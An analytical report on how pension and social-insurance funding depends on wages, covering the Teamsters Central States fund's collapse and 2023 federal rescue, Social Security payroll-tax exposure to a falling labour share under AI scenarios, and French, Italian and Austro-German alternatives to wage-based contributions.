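In 2016 about three in five inactive members were drawing pensions, so the fund had roughly one active member for every three pensioners. A few years later, when its assets had shrunk to $12.3 billion, it had one active member for every four pensioners, according to *Central States Fund Falls to $12.3 Billion* by Teamsters for Democratic Union, a reform group within the union.

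The number of inactive members would have grown anyway as drivers aged. But if the fund had kept as many active members as it had in 1982, it would still have had one for each inactive member in 2016.

The number of contributing employers fell even faster than the number of workers, from 12,000 in 1980 to 1,800 by 2015, according to Transport Topics' *Financial Woes of Teamsters' Central States Pension Fund Hurt Employers, Too*. Nyhan (2013) told Congress in *Strengthening the Multiemployer Pension System* that only four of the fund's 50 largest employers in 1980 were still in business in 2013. About half of the fund's benefit payments went to retirees whose employers had closed without paying their share.

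A levy on freight, like the miners' royalty on coal, would not have saved the fund, because the freight had moved to companies outside the union contract, which would not have paid the levy.

### UPS leaves

The parcel company UPS employed about 30% of the fund's active members and made about a third of the contributions. It left the fund in December 2007, paying a lump sum of $6.1 billion to settle its withdrawal liability. A UPS official told GAO that the company did not want to end up as the only contributing employer in any plan.

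Teamsters for a Democratic Union, in *1,500 Kroger Teamsters Exit the Central States Fund*, blames the deal for much of the fund's decline, because the fund gave up $700 million a year for a single payment worth less than nine years of contributions. That comparison is too harsh, since UPS's contributions would also have had to pay for the new pensions its workers earned by staying in the fund. The larger loss was that the fund could no longer ask UPS to help cover future shortfalls.

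The fund invested UPS's payment just before the crash of 2008, when its investments lost about 26%. At that rate, the payment lost $1.6 billion in value within a year, and UPS did not have to make up any of the loss.

### The arithmetic of a mature plan

Pension specialists call a plan with few active members "mature". Such a plan has trouble recovering from a loss because few people are left to pay for it. A $1 billion investment loss comes to $10,000 per active member in a plan with 100,000 active members, but $50,000 in a plan with 20,000.

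Central States lost $7.5 billion on its investments in 2008 and had 98,799 active members at the end of the year, so it lost about $76,000 per active member. To recover the loss over 15 years, assuming the fund earned the 7.5% a year it had expected, employers would have had to pay about $165 more a week for each worker. In 2003 freight companies had paid a total of $170 a week for each worker. If the fund had still had as many active members as in 1982, the increase would have been about $51 a week.

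Mature plans also have to sell assets to pay pensions. If a fund has assets A, receives contributions C and pays benefits and expenses B, the return it needs in a year to keep its assets level is

r = (B − C) / A

In 2008 Central States started with $26.8 billion and paid out $1.8 billion more than it received. It needed a return of 6.7% to keep its assets from shrinking, which was ambitious but not absurd. In 2012 it started with $17.6 billion, paid out $2.8 billion and received $0.7 billion, so it needed 12%. The fund's actuaries also estimated that it would have to earn 12% every year to avoid running out of money.

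At the start of 2008, the actuaries still projected that the fund would have all the money it needed by 2029. A year later it had lost over a third of its assets. A 26% return in 2009 recovered only about $2 billion of the $9.4 billion decline, because the return applied to a smaller fund that was still paying out pensions.

Employers could not close the gap by contributing more. Freight companies' contributions doubled to more than $340 a week between 2003 and 2013. An 8% increase in contributions across the fund would have raised about $56 million in its first year, against a shortfall of $2.1 billion. Nyhan said that raising the rate by 8% every year indefinitely would delay insolvency by only two months.

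Poor investment returns contributed to Central States' shortfall. GAO estimates that the fund would have held 91% of the money it needed if it had earned 7.5% every year from 2000 to 2014, instead of about 4.9%. But similar plans earned about the same, and the average multiemployer plan recovered. Central States had 72% of the money it needed at the start of 2001, and the average multiemployer plan had 69% that year. By 2015, Central States had fallen to 48%, while the average plan had risen to 78%. The loss of contributing members is the most likely reason for much of that difference.

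### The rejected cuts

A 2006 federal law let troubled plans reduce some benefits for people still working, but not the pensions of people who had already retired. At Central States, retirees accounted for 85% of what the fund owed. A 2014 law therefore allowed plans that were running out of money to cut pensions they were already paying, if the Treasury approved.

Central States applied to cut pensions in September 2015. Its proposal exempted people over 75 or limited their cuts, but nearly 50,000 retirees would have faced larger cuts than others, according to Transport Topics' *With Union Pensions in Jeopardy, Fund Appeals to Congress for Aid*. Hundreds of retirees objected at public hearings, and some said they could lose their homes.

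The Treasury rejected the application in May 2016. It found that the cuts could not reasonably be expected to prevent insolvency, that they were not distributed fairly, and that ordinary members would not understand the notices explaining them. By 2017 the fund said that too much time had passed for cuts to save it.

The fund's actuaries forecast that it would run out of money on January 1, 2025. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal agency that insures private pensions, would then have stepped in, but it guarantees at most $12,870 a year to a multiemployer pensioner with 30 years of service. The agency's insurance fund for these plans was likely to run out at about the same time. If it had, most pensioners who relied on it would have received less than $2,000 a year.

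This was the argument for accepting cuts. In 2013 Nyhan had supported a similar proposal, under which the fund expected to pay $72 billion in pensions over 50 years, compared with $28 billion if it became insolvent. Retirees who opposed the cuts were in effect betting that Congress would provide the money, which it eventually did.

### The rescue of 2021

In March 2021 the American Rescue Plan Act created special financial assistance for failing multiemployer plans, after the separate rescue of the miners' plan in December 2019. A plan receives a lump sum that it does not have to repay and that should let it pay full benefits through 2051. The money comes from general taxation, not from the PBGC's insurance premiums, according to PBGC's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*.

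Central States received a $35.8 billion rescue in January 2023. That is about $100,000 for each of its 357,056 members, or about $730,000 for each active member in the reform group's last count before the rescue. A union contract could not have raised that much from the members still working.

By the end of 2025, the PBGC had approved about $74 billion for 174 plans with some 1.4 million members, according to *Currents* (2026), a newsletter for the trustees of such plans. Almost half of the money went to Central States. Another 22 plans had until the end of 2026 to submit revised applications, and the PBGC expects a final cost of about $79 billion, according to Milliman, an actuarial firm.

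Plans must put at least two-thirds of the aid into high-quality bonds or similar investments and may put the rest into shares, according to PLANSPONSOR. The bond minimum makes sense for a mature plan, which cannot rely on its few active members to cover the losses from another crash. Central States has gone further and holds all of its $39 billion in bonds.

The rules also discourage employers from leaving the fund as soon as taxpayers have filled the gap. When Central States calculates what a departing employer owes, it counts the aid gradually over 16 years. The trucking company Yellow, which went bankrupt, argued that the aid should reduce its debt to pension funds. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Yellow's appeal, which left the company owing billions of dollars, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review Yellow Corp. Ch. 11 Pension Liabilities*.

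The aid has not rebuilt the contribution base. The 90 groups of workers that have joined since the fund received it have only 1,600 members in total. In roughly the first three months of 2025, Central States collected $134 million in contributions and paid out $951 million in benefits and expenses. The fund now depends on its investments, and general taxation has replaced most of what employers once paid for drivers' work.

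### Who should have paid

Retirees and their supporters argue that the government had promised to protect these pensions. Federal rules required the fund to tell members in plain English that the PBGC insured their benefits, and by 2013 the fund had paid the agency $60 million in premiums.

The rescue cost about 600 times that sum. But Congress set the premium, and from 1988 to 2005 it charged multiemployer plans only $2.60 a year per member. The members could hardly have known that their insurance was so badly underpriced.

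The rescue also protected retirees from many other trades who relied on the PBGC's multiemployer insurance fund. Without the aid, the failure of Central States could have exhausted that fund. The multiemployer programme went from a deficit of $65.1 billion in 2017 to a surplus of $2.6 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026). According to *Saving Pensions*, an account by congressional Democrats, the rescue also helped employers that might otherwise have faced heavier costs, including 1,005 at Central States.

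Critics can point to the fund's own record. In the 1970s its trustees lent heavily to hotels and casinos in Las Vegas, and a Labor Department lawsuit put the fund under court supervision from 1982. The trustees then raised benefits, although the fund had never had more than three-quarters of the money it needed. In 1985 a driver with 30 years of contributions could retire at any age on $1,000 a month. By 1998 the monthly pension for freight drivers was $3,000, roughly double the 1985 amount after inflation, while the number of active members had fallen by almost a third.

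The increases committed a shrinking group of employers to larger payments for decades. They looked affordable at the time because share prices were rising and the fund's finances were improving. The rescue left taxpayers, many of whom have no such pension, to pay for part of the increases. A rescue that restored most pensions in full but reduced the most generous ones would have been cheaper and harder to criticise.

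The aid has also had administrative problems. In April 2024, according to PBGC, Central States returned $126.5 million that it had received because of inaccurate membership data. Twenty-two plans that had already been wound up have since sued the agency, alleging that it is unlawfully blocking $450 million of aid, according to Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program*.

### Grocery workers and 3 million lost hours

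The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents many American supermarket staff, does blame technology for lost contributions. Its membership in 110 Kroger stores around Dallas has fallen from 12,800 in 2018 to 8,900, and members work 3 million fewer hours, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI*. Bryan Wynn, the union's national bargaining director, said those lost hours "don't go into a pension fund". At a contribution of $2 an hour, for example, the funds would lose $6 million.

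Wynn blamed software rather than self-checkout machines. He said Kroger uses an AI product to track how shoppers move through its stores and cuts staff hours to match the busy times in each department. He also complained that the company does not replace people who leave. The Nation describes a similar dispute in Colorado, where a UFCW branch planned to bargain over staffing as stores relied more on self-checkout and online orders, but it gives no figure for the hours lost.

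The union's figures are at least consistent with each other. The 3 million hours come to about 770 for each of the 3,900 members it lost, or 15 hours a week if the total covers one year, which is plausible for part-time staff.

The decline is smaller when measured from 2013 instead of 2018. In October 2013 the contract covered 9,450 workers in 92 stores around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to Kroger (2013), and today's membership is only 6% below that. Staffing per store may have fallen more, from 103 workers to about 81 members if there are still 110 stores. But the two counts measure different things, because Texas has a right-to-work law and some workers under the contract may not belong to the union.

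It is harder to establish why hours fell than that they fell. Online shopping, competition from other chains and a decision to run stores with fewer staff could all reduce hours without AI. Wynn's explanation would be much more convincing if hours had fallen further in stores that used the software than in similar stores that did not. Kroger announced in October 2026 that it would cut 3,000 jobs over three years as it expands its use of AI. This does not settle the question, because those are corporate jobs, according to KIRO 7's *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (2026), and the union counted store jobs.

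## The US Social Security payroll tax under AI scenarios

Almost everyone who works in the US pays into Social Security, the public pension system. About 185 million people paid its tax in 2025, so the decline of a single industry, which badly damaged the truck drivers' fund, would barely affect it. A fall in workers' share of national income would affect it directly, and several studies in 2026 estimated how AI might affect US public finances if that happened.

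### The tax and the two trust funds

The 12.4% Social Security payroll tax applies to wages up to $184,500 in 2026, so a job can bring in at most $22,878 a year, whether it pays $184,500 or $10 million. Of the 12.4%, 10.6 points go to a trust fund for retirees and survivors and 1.8 points to a fund for disabled workers. The calculations below leave out Medicare's separate hospital insurance tax, which is 2.9% and has no wage ceiling.

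The retirement fund received $1,249 billion in 2025 and spent $1,449 billion. It covered the difference from its reserves, which stood at $2,338 billion at the end of the year. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees, the officials who oversee the funds, expect these reserves to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. The fund may not borrow, so from then on it could pay only 78% of scheduled benefits, a cut of 22%. A cut of about that size would cost a typical couple retiring in 2033 $18,400 a year, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). The disability fund can pay full benefits until at least 2100. If Congress merged the two, their joint reserves would last until the third quarter of 2034.

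Over 75 years, the two funds together face a gap of 4.42% of taxable payroll, the wages on which the tax is charged. If Congress immediately raised the rate from 12.4% to 16.82%, the funds could pay full benefits until 2100 and end with a year's costs in reserve. Taxable payroll is about $11 trillion in 2026, so the increase would cost workers and employers roughly $490 billion in its first year. Shin (2026), in *Social Security Outlook, June 2026*, estimated a similar gap of 4.65% with a very different method, a University of Pennsylvania model that simulates individual earnings histories and families.

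### Why the gap widened in 2026

The gap had been 3.82% a year earlier. The table combines the figures of the trustees and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

| Change since the 2025 report | Effect on the gap (points of taxable payroll) |
|---|---|
| Lower birth rates | +0.35 |
| Fewer temporary or unlawfully present immigrants | +0.21 |
| Tax law of July 2025 | +0.16 |
| Adding the year 2100 to the calculation | +0.07 |
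| New methods and data | +0.05 |
| Faster growth of productivity and wages | −0.10 |
| Higher death rates | −0.09 |
| Other changes | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.60 |

Automation caused none of the increase. The trustees now expect women to have 1.75 children on average in the long run, down from 1.90, which means fewer future workers. The tax law reduced the income tax that retirees pay on their pensions, and part of that tax goes to the trust funds.

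Productivity is the only item that AI might have influenced, and it narrowed the gap. The economist Alicia Munnell, however, doubts that the trustees had good reason to raise their productivity forecast. In *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026), she points out that they expect productivity to grow by 1.62% a year until 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects about 1.3%.

The trustees' actuaries are also cautious about AI. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) finds no consensus on how much AI will raise productivity, or for how long. Productivity grew by only 1.20% a year between 2007 and 2019, and the long-run forecast is 1.63%. A boost from AI might therefore only raise growth to the rate already forecast.

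Faster wage growth would help Social Security's finances only modestly. The trustees raised their forecast of real wage growth until 2035 from 1.44% to 1.72% a year, and this and the other economic changes together closed about 2% of the funding gap.

### The payroll-tax formula

The tax's yield as a share of the economy is the product of three numbers:

payroll tax ÷ GDP = tax rate × taxable share of pay × labour share

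The labour share was 58.0% of GDP in 2025, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). Pay here includes wages, fringe benefits and the income of the self-employed. The taxable share of pay follows from two other figures. Social Security will cost 15.37% of taxable payroll in 2026, or 5.3% of GDP, so taxable payroll must be about 34.5% of GDP. That is 59.5% of all pay, and the formula gives

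0.124 × 0.595 × 0.580 = 4.28% of GDP

The Social Security payroll tax does not apply to about two fifths of employees' compensation. Wages made up only 82.4% of compensation in 2025, and most of the rest was health insurance, pension contributions and employers' social insurance payments. Roughly a sixth of covered earnings are above the ceiling on taxable earnings, and the system does not cover some government employees.

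These figures imply a 2026 GDP of about $32 trillion, at which each percentage point of the labour share brings Social Security roughly $24 billion a year. The table holds the tax rate, the taxable share and GDP constant. Its last column shows how much larger GDP would have to be to make up for the lost revenue.

| Labour share | Payroll tax (% of GDP) | Payroll tax (2026 dollars) | Change | Extra GDP needed |
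|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.2% | 4.51 | $1,446 billion | +$76 billion | none |
| 58.0% | 4.28 | $1,370 billion | | |
| 55.0% | 4.06 | $1,299 billion | −$71 billion | 5.5% |
| 53.0% | 3.91 | $1,252 billion | −$118 billion | 9.4% |
| 50.0% | 3.69 | $1,181 billion | −$189 billion | 16% |

A five-point fall would add $118 billion to a yearly cash deficit that is already $270 billion.

The first row is the trustees' forecast for 2035. They expect the labour share to regain most of what it has lost, since it averaged 62.1% from 1969 to 2019. If it stayed at 58.0%, the tax would bring in about 5% less in 2035 than they project. That shortfall would equal about 0.65% of the taxable payroll they expect that year, slightly more than the 0.60 points by which the 75-year gap widened in 2026. The effect over 75 years would be smaller, because lower wages eventually reduce pensions too.

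The trustees project that wages will fall from 82.4% of employees' compensation to 76.4% by 2100, mainly because employers will spend more on health insurance, which is not subject to the payroll tax. This alone would shrink the tax base by about 7%, the same effect as a four-point fall in the labour share.

### Pay above the ceiling

Social Security can also lose money when total pay stays the same. Suppose a firm replaces an accountant on $100,000 with software and adds the $100,000 to the salary of an engineer who already earns $250,000. The labour share does not change, but Social Security loses $12,400 a year because the engineer's salary was already above the cap on taxable earnings.

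The share of covered US earnings below the taxable ceiling fell substantially between 1983 and 2000, to 82.6%, and has mostly stayed at or above that level since. The Social Security Administration assumes 82.5% for 2035, and 81% in its pessimistic case. If AI concentrated pay and the share fell to 80%, the payroll tax would lose about 3% of its revenue, or $42 billion a year at the 2026 level. A 1.8-point fall in the labour share would reduce revenue by about the same amount.

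The ceiling on taxable pay rises with the average wage, which includes pay above the ceiling. Growth in top salaries therefore raises the ceiling, but by a smaller percentage. If top salaries rose 30% while the average wage rose 5%, the ceiling would rise only 5%.

Removing the ceiling on taxable earnings would end this kind of loss, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that it would close about half of Social Security's 75-year funding gap. It would not help if income moved from salaries to profits.

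### The delayed offset

Lower wages eventually reduce what Social Security owes as well as what it collects. The formula for a new pension follows the average wage, so when wages stagnate, people who retire later receive smaller pensions than they otherwise would have. Pensions that people already receive rise only with consumer prices, so stagnant wages do not reduce them.

In a simplified system where contributions exactly cover pensions and each pension lasts 20 years, about as long as a 65-year-old American can expect to live, a lasting 10% drop in average wages below their expected path would cut contributions by 10% at once. Costs would fall more slowly. Each year a twentieth of the pensioners would die and be replaced by new ones with pensions 10% lower, so costs would be down 0.5% in the first year and 5% after ten years. They would match contributions again only after 20 years. By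 then the shortfalls would add up to almost a full year's contributions, which would have to come from other sources.

Reserves can cover such a gap. At the start of 2026 the retirement fund held about one and a half times its yearly costs, but it would have no reserves left after 2032. The delay also explains Shin's finding that wage growth matters more for Social Security in the short run than in the long run.

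However, the offset depends on the average wage, and automation may reduce total wages without reducing the average. For example, if 20 workers earn $40,000 each and 80 earn $80,000 each, total wages are $7.2 million and the average is $72,000. If machines replace the 20 lower-paid workers, total wages fall 11% to $6.4 million, but the average rises 11% to $80,000. Contributions fall while new pensions increase. In Barr's equation, the pension P depends on the average wage W but not on the number of workers L.

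If AI mainly replaced well-paid office workers, the average wage would fall and the offset would be stronger. So the same loss of payroll can leave Social Security's finances in very different condition a generation later, depending on whose jobs disappear.

### Total revenue and payroll revenue

The 2026 studies cover the whole federal budget, including taxes on profits, capital gains and high salaries. Revenue from these taxes might grow in an AI boom, but it would go to the Treasury. Almost all of the retirement fund's income comes from the payroll tax, interest and the income tax on pensions, so Congress would have to pass a law to give the fund a share of the other gains.

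*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, by the research organisation RAND, concludes that the loss of high-income jobs would reduce federal revenue disproportionately. That is true of the income tax, whose rates rise with income, but not of the Social Security payroll tax, which applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's annual earnings. Losing a job that pays $500,000 therefore reduces Social Security's revenue no more than losing one that pays $184,500.

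John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale published estimates for 2030 in July 2026. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year and the labour share falls. Federal revenue would then be up to $216 billion (3.3%) above the CBO's forecast, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

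The difference arises because the United States taxes capital more lightly than work. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top income tax rate is 37% on wages, compared with 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Much capital is also held in tax-advantaged retirement accounts and endowments. Revenue barely changes in the slow-growth scenario, and even the $216 billion is only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects in 2030.

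Payroll tax revenue could fall even as total revenue rises. If revenue grows roughly in line with GDP when income shares stay fixed, the Yale figures imply GDP would be 6% to 7% above the forecast. Payroll tax revenue would then be below forecast if the labour share fell by more than about 3.6 percentage points.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), of Harvard and Brookings, look 30 years ahead. They start from the CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% to 175% of GDP. Their four scenarios are illustrative, and they assign no probabilities to them.

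| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points of GDP lower |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs created | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
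| Lasting job losses | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt falls relative to the forecast in every row, mostly for reasons other than higher revenue. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only 2 come from extra revenue. Pensions are part of that spending, because people who have already retired get no share of the economic growth. Dynan and colleagues suspect the improvement is partly an illusion, because Congress might not let retirees and public services fall so far behind.

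The second scenario is better for the federal budget than the first but worse for the payroll tax. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households, so total revenue is higher when they receive all the gains. But more of their pay is above the payroll tax ceiling, so payroll revenue falls.

In the fourth scenario the economy grows even faster, but debt is no lower than in the second because the extra capital income is taxed at only about 15%, by Dynan and colleagues' estimate. If workers in the richest fifth shared that income, debt would be 94 points lower instead of 49.

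The fourth scenario would be the worst for Social Security. GDP is 35% higher after 30 years and none of the gain reaches workers, so a labour share of 58% would fall to about 43%, and the payroll tax would fall from 4.3% of GDP to 3.2%. In dollars, the tax would raise no more than without AI. If the 6% of workers who lost their jobs had earned average pay, it would raise 6% less. People out of work for years would also build up smaller pensions, which would later save the fund money.

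The government's response could add to the fund's costs. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress might lower the age for a full pension, which it has raised from 65 to 67, so that older workers would leave jobs to younger ones. It might also abolish payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. General taxes would then have to pay for pensions, and Dynan and colleagues warn that this would undermine the idea that workers have earned them.

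In the Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modelled the next ten years. A once-in-a-generation productivity boom could reduce the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but they think AI's particular effects could cancel more than half of that reduction.

Two of those effects bear directly on Social Security. Income would shift from labour to capital, and better medicine would let people live longer and draw their pensions for more years. The other three are higher interest rates, more people claiming income support, and more defence spending in an AI arms race. Harris and colleagues found that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable. That finding does not automatically apply to the retirement fund, which benefits from growth only if wages grow too.

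*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes an extreme scenario in which the labour share falls to 22.9% but the economy grows by 10% a year. Transferring 5.3% of GDP to workers would keep them, as a group, as well off as they would have been without AI. The payroll tax would raise only about 1.7% of GDP, but with growth that fast, its dollar revenue would return to its original level in about ten years, even if the whole fall in the labour share happened at once.

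The blog suggests compensating workers by taxing labour less and other things more. This is a reasonable way to help people with jobs, but Social Security would then depend on whatever Congress chose to tax instead.

### Is the labour share falling?

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. It adds that higher taxes on capital would discourage the investment that AI needs. In its model, total tax revenue would stay below its starting level for ten years only if the labour share kept falling throughout, to about 21%.

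If GDP grew by 4% a year and the labour share fell to about 38% by the tenth year, a tax on wages alone would bring in less that year than at the start. Even constant revenue would not be enough for a pension system with a growing number of retirees. Social Security's costs are set to rise by more than 5% in 2026 alone.

ITIF describes the labour share as relatively stable, mostly between 57% and 64% since the 1950s. Its figure for 2023, 57%, is at the bottom of that range. On the measure used by the Social Security Trustees, the labour share averaged 60.4% from 2007 to 2019, rose to 61.7% in 2020 and fell to 58.0% by 2025. The drop of 3.7 points in five years was about seven times as fast as the average decline ITIF reports for the past 73 years. Starting from 2020 somewhat overstates the recent decline, because the labour share was unusually high in that pandemic year. Measured from the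 2007 to 2019 average, the decline is 2.4 points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different labor share series, for nonfarm businesses. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, reported a record low in January. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, reported that the share was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, again the lowest since the series began in 1947. This level is not comparable with the trustees' 58.0%, but the share is well below its historical norm in both series.

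The employment figures fit ITIF's view better. Hours worked rose by 0.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and unemployment averaged 4.3% in 2025. The Tax Foundation, another sceptic, sees no evidence so far of massive disruption and considers it a weak case that AI is the main reason for the slower market in entry-level office jobs.

Productivity was 2.9% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, while real hourly compensation was 1.4% higher. ITIF's argument that displaced workers will find new jobs does not address this gap, because the labour share can fall even if everyone stays employed. The figures also do not show that AI is responsible, because the average was already lower in 2007 to 2019 than over the previous decades, before companies used AI widely.

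ITIF is right that AI has not yet caused mass job losses, but wrong to treat a stable labour share as the safe assumption. The trustees' expectation that the share will recover to 61.2% by 2035 is also doubtful. That could happen if pay catches up with productivity, as it has after some earlier declines, but the latest figures suggest otherwise.

Congress will probably have to change Social Security before AI's effect on payroll tax revenue is clear, because the retirement fund's reserves run out in 2032. Raising the payroll tax rate to 16.82% would fill the present gap but make the system more dependent on wages. Each percentage point lost from the labour share would then cost Social Security about $32 billion a year, up from $24 billion. France and Italy have instead widened the tax base to include other income or value added as well as pay.

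## France, Italy, Germany and Austria: paying for social insurance from more than wages

France taxes almost all household income, not only wages, to pay for social insurance, and Italy replaced health contributions with a tax on the value that firms add. German and Austrian politicians have argued over a similar charge on firms since about 1980, but neither country has adopted it.

### France's general social contribution

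Michel Rocard's government created the general social contribution (CSG) in 1991 with the help of the CFDT union, according to FNEM-FO (2024), which is part of a rival union. French residents pay it on wages, pensions, investment income and gambling winnings. The Constitutional Council ruled that it was a tax, not an insurance contribution, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une nouvelle race d'impôt*. Paying it therefore does not give anyone a right to a pension.

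| Income | Before 2018 | From 2018 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 7.5% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Pensions (full rate) | 6.6% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Capital income (general rate) | 8.2% | 9.2% | 10.6% |

The government used the 2018 increase to cut employees' contributions for health and unemployment insurance. Pensioners did not pay these contributions, so a retiree with €1,500 a month at the full rate paid €25.50 more. Owners of capital faced a smaller rise than either group, as Lucas-Lundy, Rousseau and colleagues complained in *Amendement n° AS904*, which proposed a 12% rate on capital income. Parliament rejected that amendment, but the 2026 social security budget raised the general rate to 10.6%, according to Taché's *Prélèvements sociaux*.

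The CSG raised €153.8 billion in 2024, according to the union federation Solidaires. Of this, 70% came from work, 18% from pensions and other benefits, 11% from capital and the rest from gambling. Health insurance received €57 billion, care for elderly and disabled people €37 billion and unemployment insurance €18 billion.

If automation cut earnings by 10%, the CSG would lose about €11 billion, or 7% of its revenue, while a tax on wages alone would lose 10%. To make up the loss at the 2026 rate, taxable capital income would have to rise by about €100 billion, which is more than half of the roughly €180 billion that was subject to the CSG in 2024. Earnings would fall by about €117 billion, so capital income could make up the loss if nearly all of that money reached French households as taxable investment income. Profits that companies keep or pay to foreign shareholders would not help.

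Capital income is also too small a base to replace wages. Raising the rate on capital income by one percentage point would bring in €1.9 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° AS133*, a Socialist proposal. The small-business federation U2P wants to abolish the CSG on earnings, because take-home pay has fallen from 69% of gross pay in 1970 to 54%, according to LégiFiscal. Replacing that revenue from capital income alone would require raising the rate by about 57 points.

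France has further reduced its reliance on wages to fund social insurance by exempting low-paid jobs from employer contributions. For firms with more than 50 staff, employer charges on a minimum-wage job fell from 45.6% of gross pay in 1988 to 6.1% in 2025, according to the government's *Rapport d'évaluation des politiques de sécurité sociale* (2025). Exemptions cost €89 billion in 2023, and the state compensates the social insurance funds for all but about 3% of that. The funds therefore lose far less in contributions when an employer replaces a minimum-wage worker with a machine than they did in 1988.

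Despite these measures, the social security deficit doubled in two years to €21.6 billion in 2025, according to Senator Delahaye (2026).

### Italy's tax on the value that firms add

Italy's regional tax on productive activities, IRAP, took effect on January 1, 1998. It replaced health service contributions, a local income tax and several smaller levies, according to Mondaq (1998). The money goes to the regions to pay for the health service.

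A private firm originally owed IRAP on its revenue minus its costs other than staff. This was roughly its value added, which is divided between its workers, lenders and owners. Public bodies pay on salaries instead, according to *Public bodies* in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, so a ministry that cuts its salary bill by automating its offices pays less towards health care.

A firm could owe IRAP in a year when it lost money. If its sales exceeded its purchases by €3 million and its wages came to €3.5 million, it lost €500,000 and still owed tax on €3 million. Italy's reforms of 2015 and 2016 let firms deduct the whole cost of permanent employees. Istat, the Italian statistics office, estimated in *The effects of tax provisions on enterprises* that this would cut the tax burden of about 40% of companies in 2016.

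The deduction changed how IRAP responds to automation. Suppose a firm has sales of €10 million, purchases of €4 million and a wage bill of €4 million, all for permanent employees. It then pays €500,000 a year for software that replaces half of those employees.

| Contribution base | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €4.0 million | €2.0 million |
| Value added (original IRAP) | €6.0 million | €5.5 million |
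| Value added minus permanent staff (IRAP after the reform) | €2.0 million | €3.5 million |

The original base shrinks only by the price of the software, because the software supplier now adds that value. Italy can tax that value if the supplier is Italian, but if the supplier is foreign, the €500,000 leaves Italy's tax base altogether.

After the reform, the firm's tax base is much smaller, but it grows when the firm replaces its workers. IRAP has become close to a tax on the return to capital. *From IRAP to CBIT* (Manzo and Monteduro, 2010) had compared the original tax with such a tax, a business income tax that roughly corresponds to IRAP with labour costs deducted. The reform gives the health service some protection against a falling labour share, but makes it rely more on profits, which fall faster than wages in a recession.

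### The "machine tax" in Germany and Austria

Herbert Ehrenberg, West Germany's Social Democratic labour minister, started a debate in the late 1970s about basing employers' social insurance contributions on value added instead of wages. Alfred Dallinger, Austria's social minister and a trade unionist, took up the idea in 1983. According to the Austrian periodical Quart (2016), Dallinger wanted a source of income for the welfare state that would survive the digital revolution, rather than more money for it.

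The levy would shift the burden toward firms that spend less of their value added on wages. Suppose wages make up 60% of value added in the whole economy and employers pay 20% of wages in contributions. A levy of 12% on value added would raise the same amount. For each €100 of value added, a cleaning company that spends €80 on wages would pay €12 instead of €16, and a chemical plant that spends €30 would pay €12 instead of €6.

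Breuss, Schebeck and Walterskirchen, in *Wertschöpfungsabgabe als Alternative zu lohnbezogenen Dienstgeberbeiträgen zum Familienlastenausgleichsfonds*, studied a switch from wages to value added as the basis for the employer contributions that pay for Austrian family benefits. Engineering, clothing and service firms would gain, and firms with a lot of capital or high profits would lose the same amount. Employment in labour-intensive firms would tend to grow slightly faster in the long run. Supporters still argue that the levy would favour employment. The Austrian news site Kontrast calls it a bonus for employment, and points out that social contributions on employment were about 41%, while the tax on profits was 25%.

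Opponents called Dallinger's proposal a machine tax and denounced him as a Luddite. *Wertschöpfungsbezogene Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Pensionsversicherung*, a review of a study that Dallinger's ministry commissioned, argues that the "machine tax" label led people to dismiss the proposal too quickly. The label is partly fair, because a levy on gross value added also taxes the money a firm sets aside to replace worn-out machines. A levy on net value added excludes that money, so it burdens investment less.

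The objection that a value-added levy would discourage investment has persisted. A 2017 study for the German labour ministry expected the levy to create jobs in the short run, but warned that heavier charges on profits and investment could later harm competitiveness, productivity and growth. *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reviewed the research for the German parliament. The economists Huchzermeier and Rürup thought switching to the levy could benefit the whole economy, and saw it as an option if digital technology destroyed many jobs. Berger, Strohner and Thomas argued that it would slow investment and reduce prosperity. The Swiss government saw no need to act, and said that if the system proved inadequate, taxes on consumption, work and capital income should come before any new tax that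 might hold back productivity.

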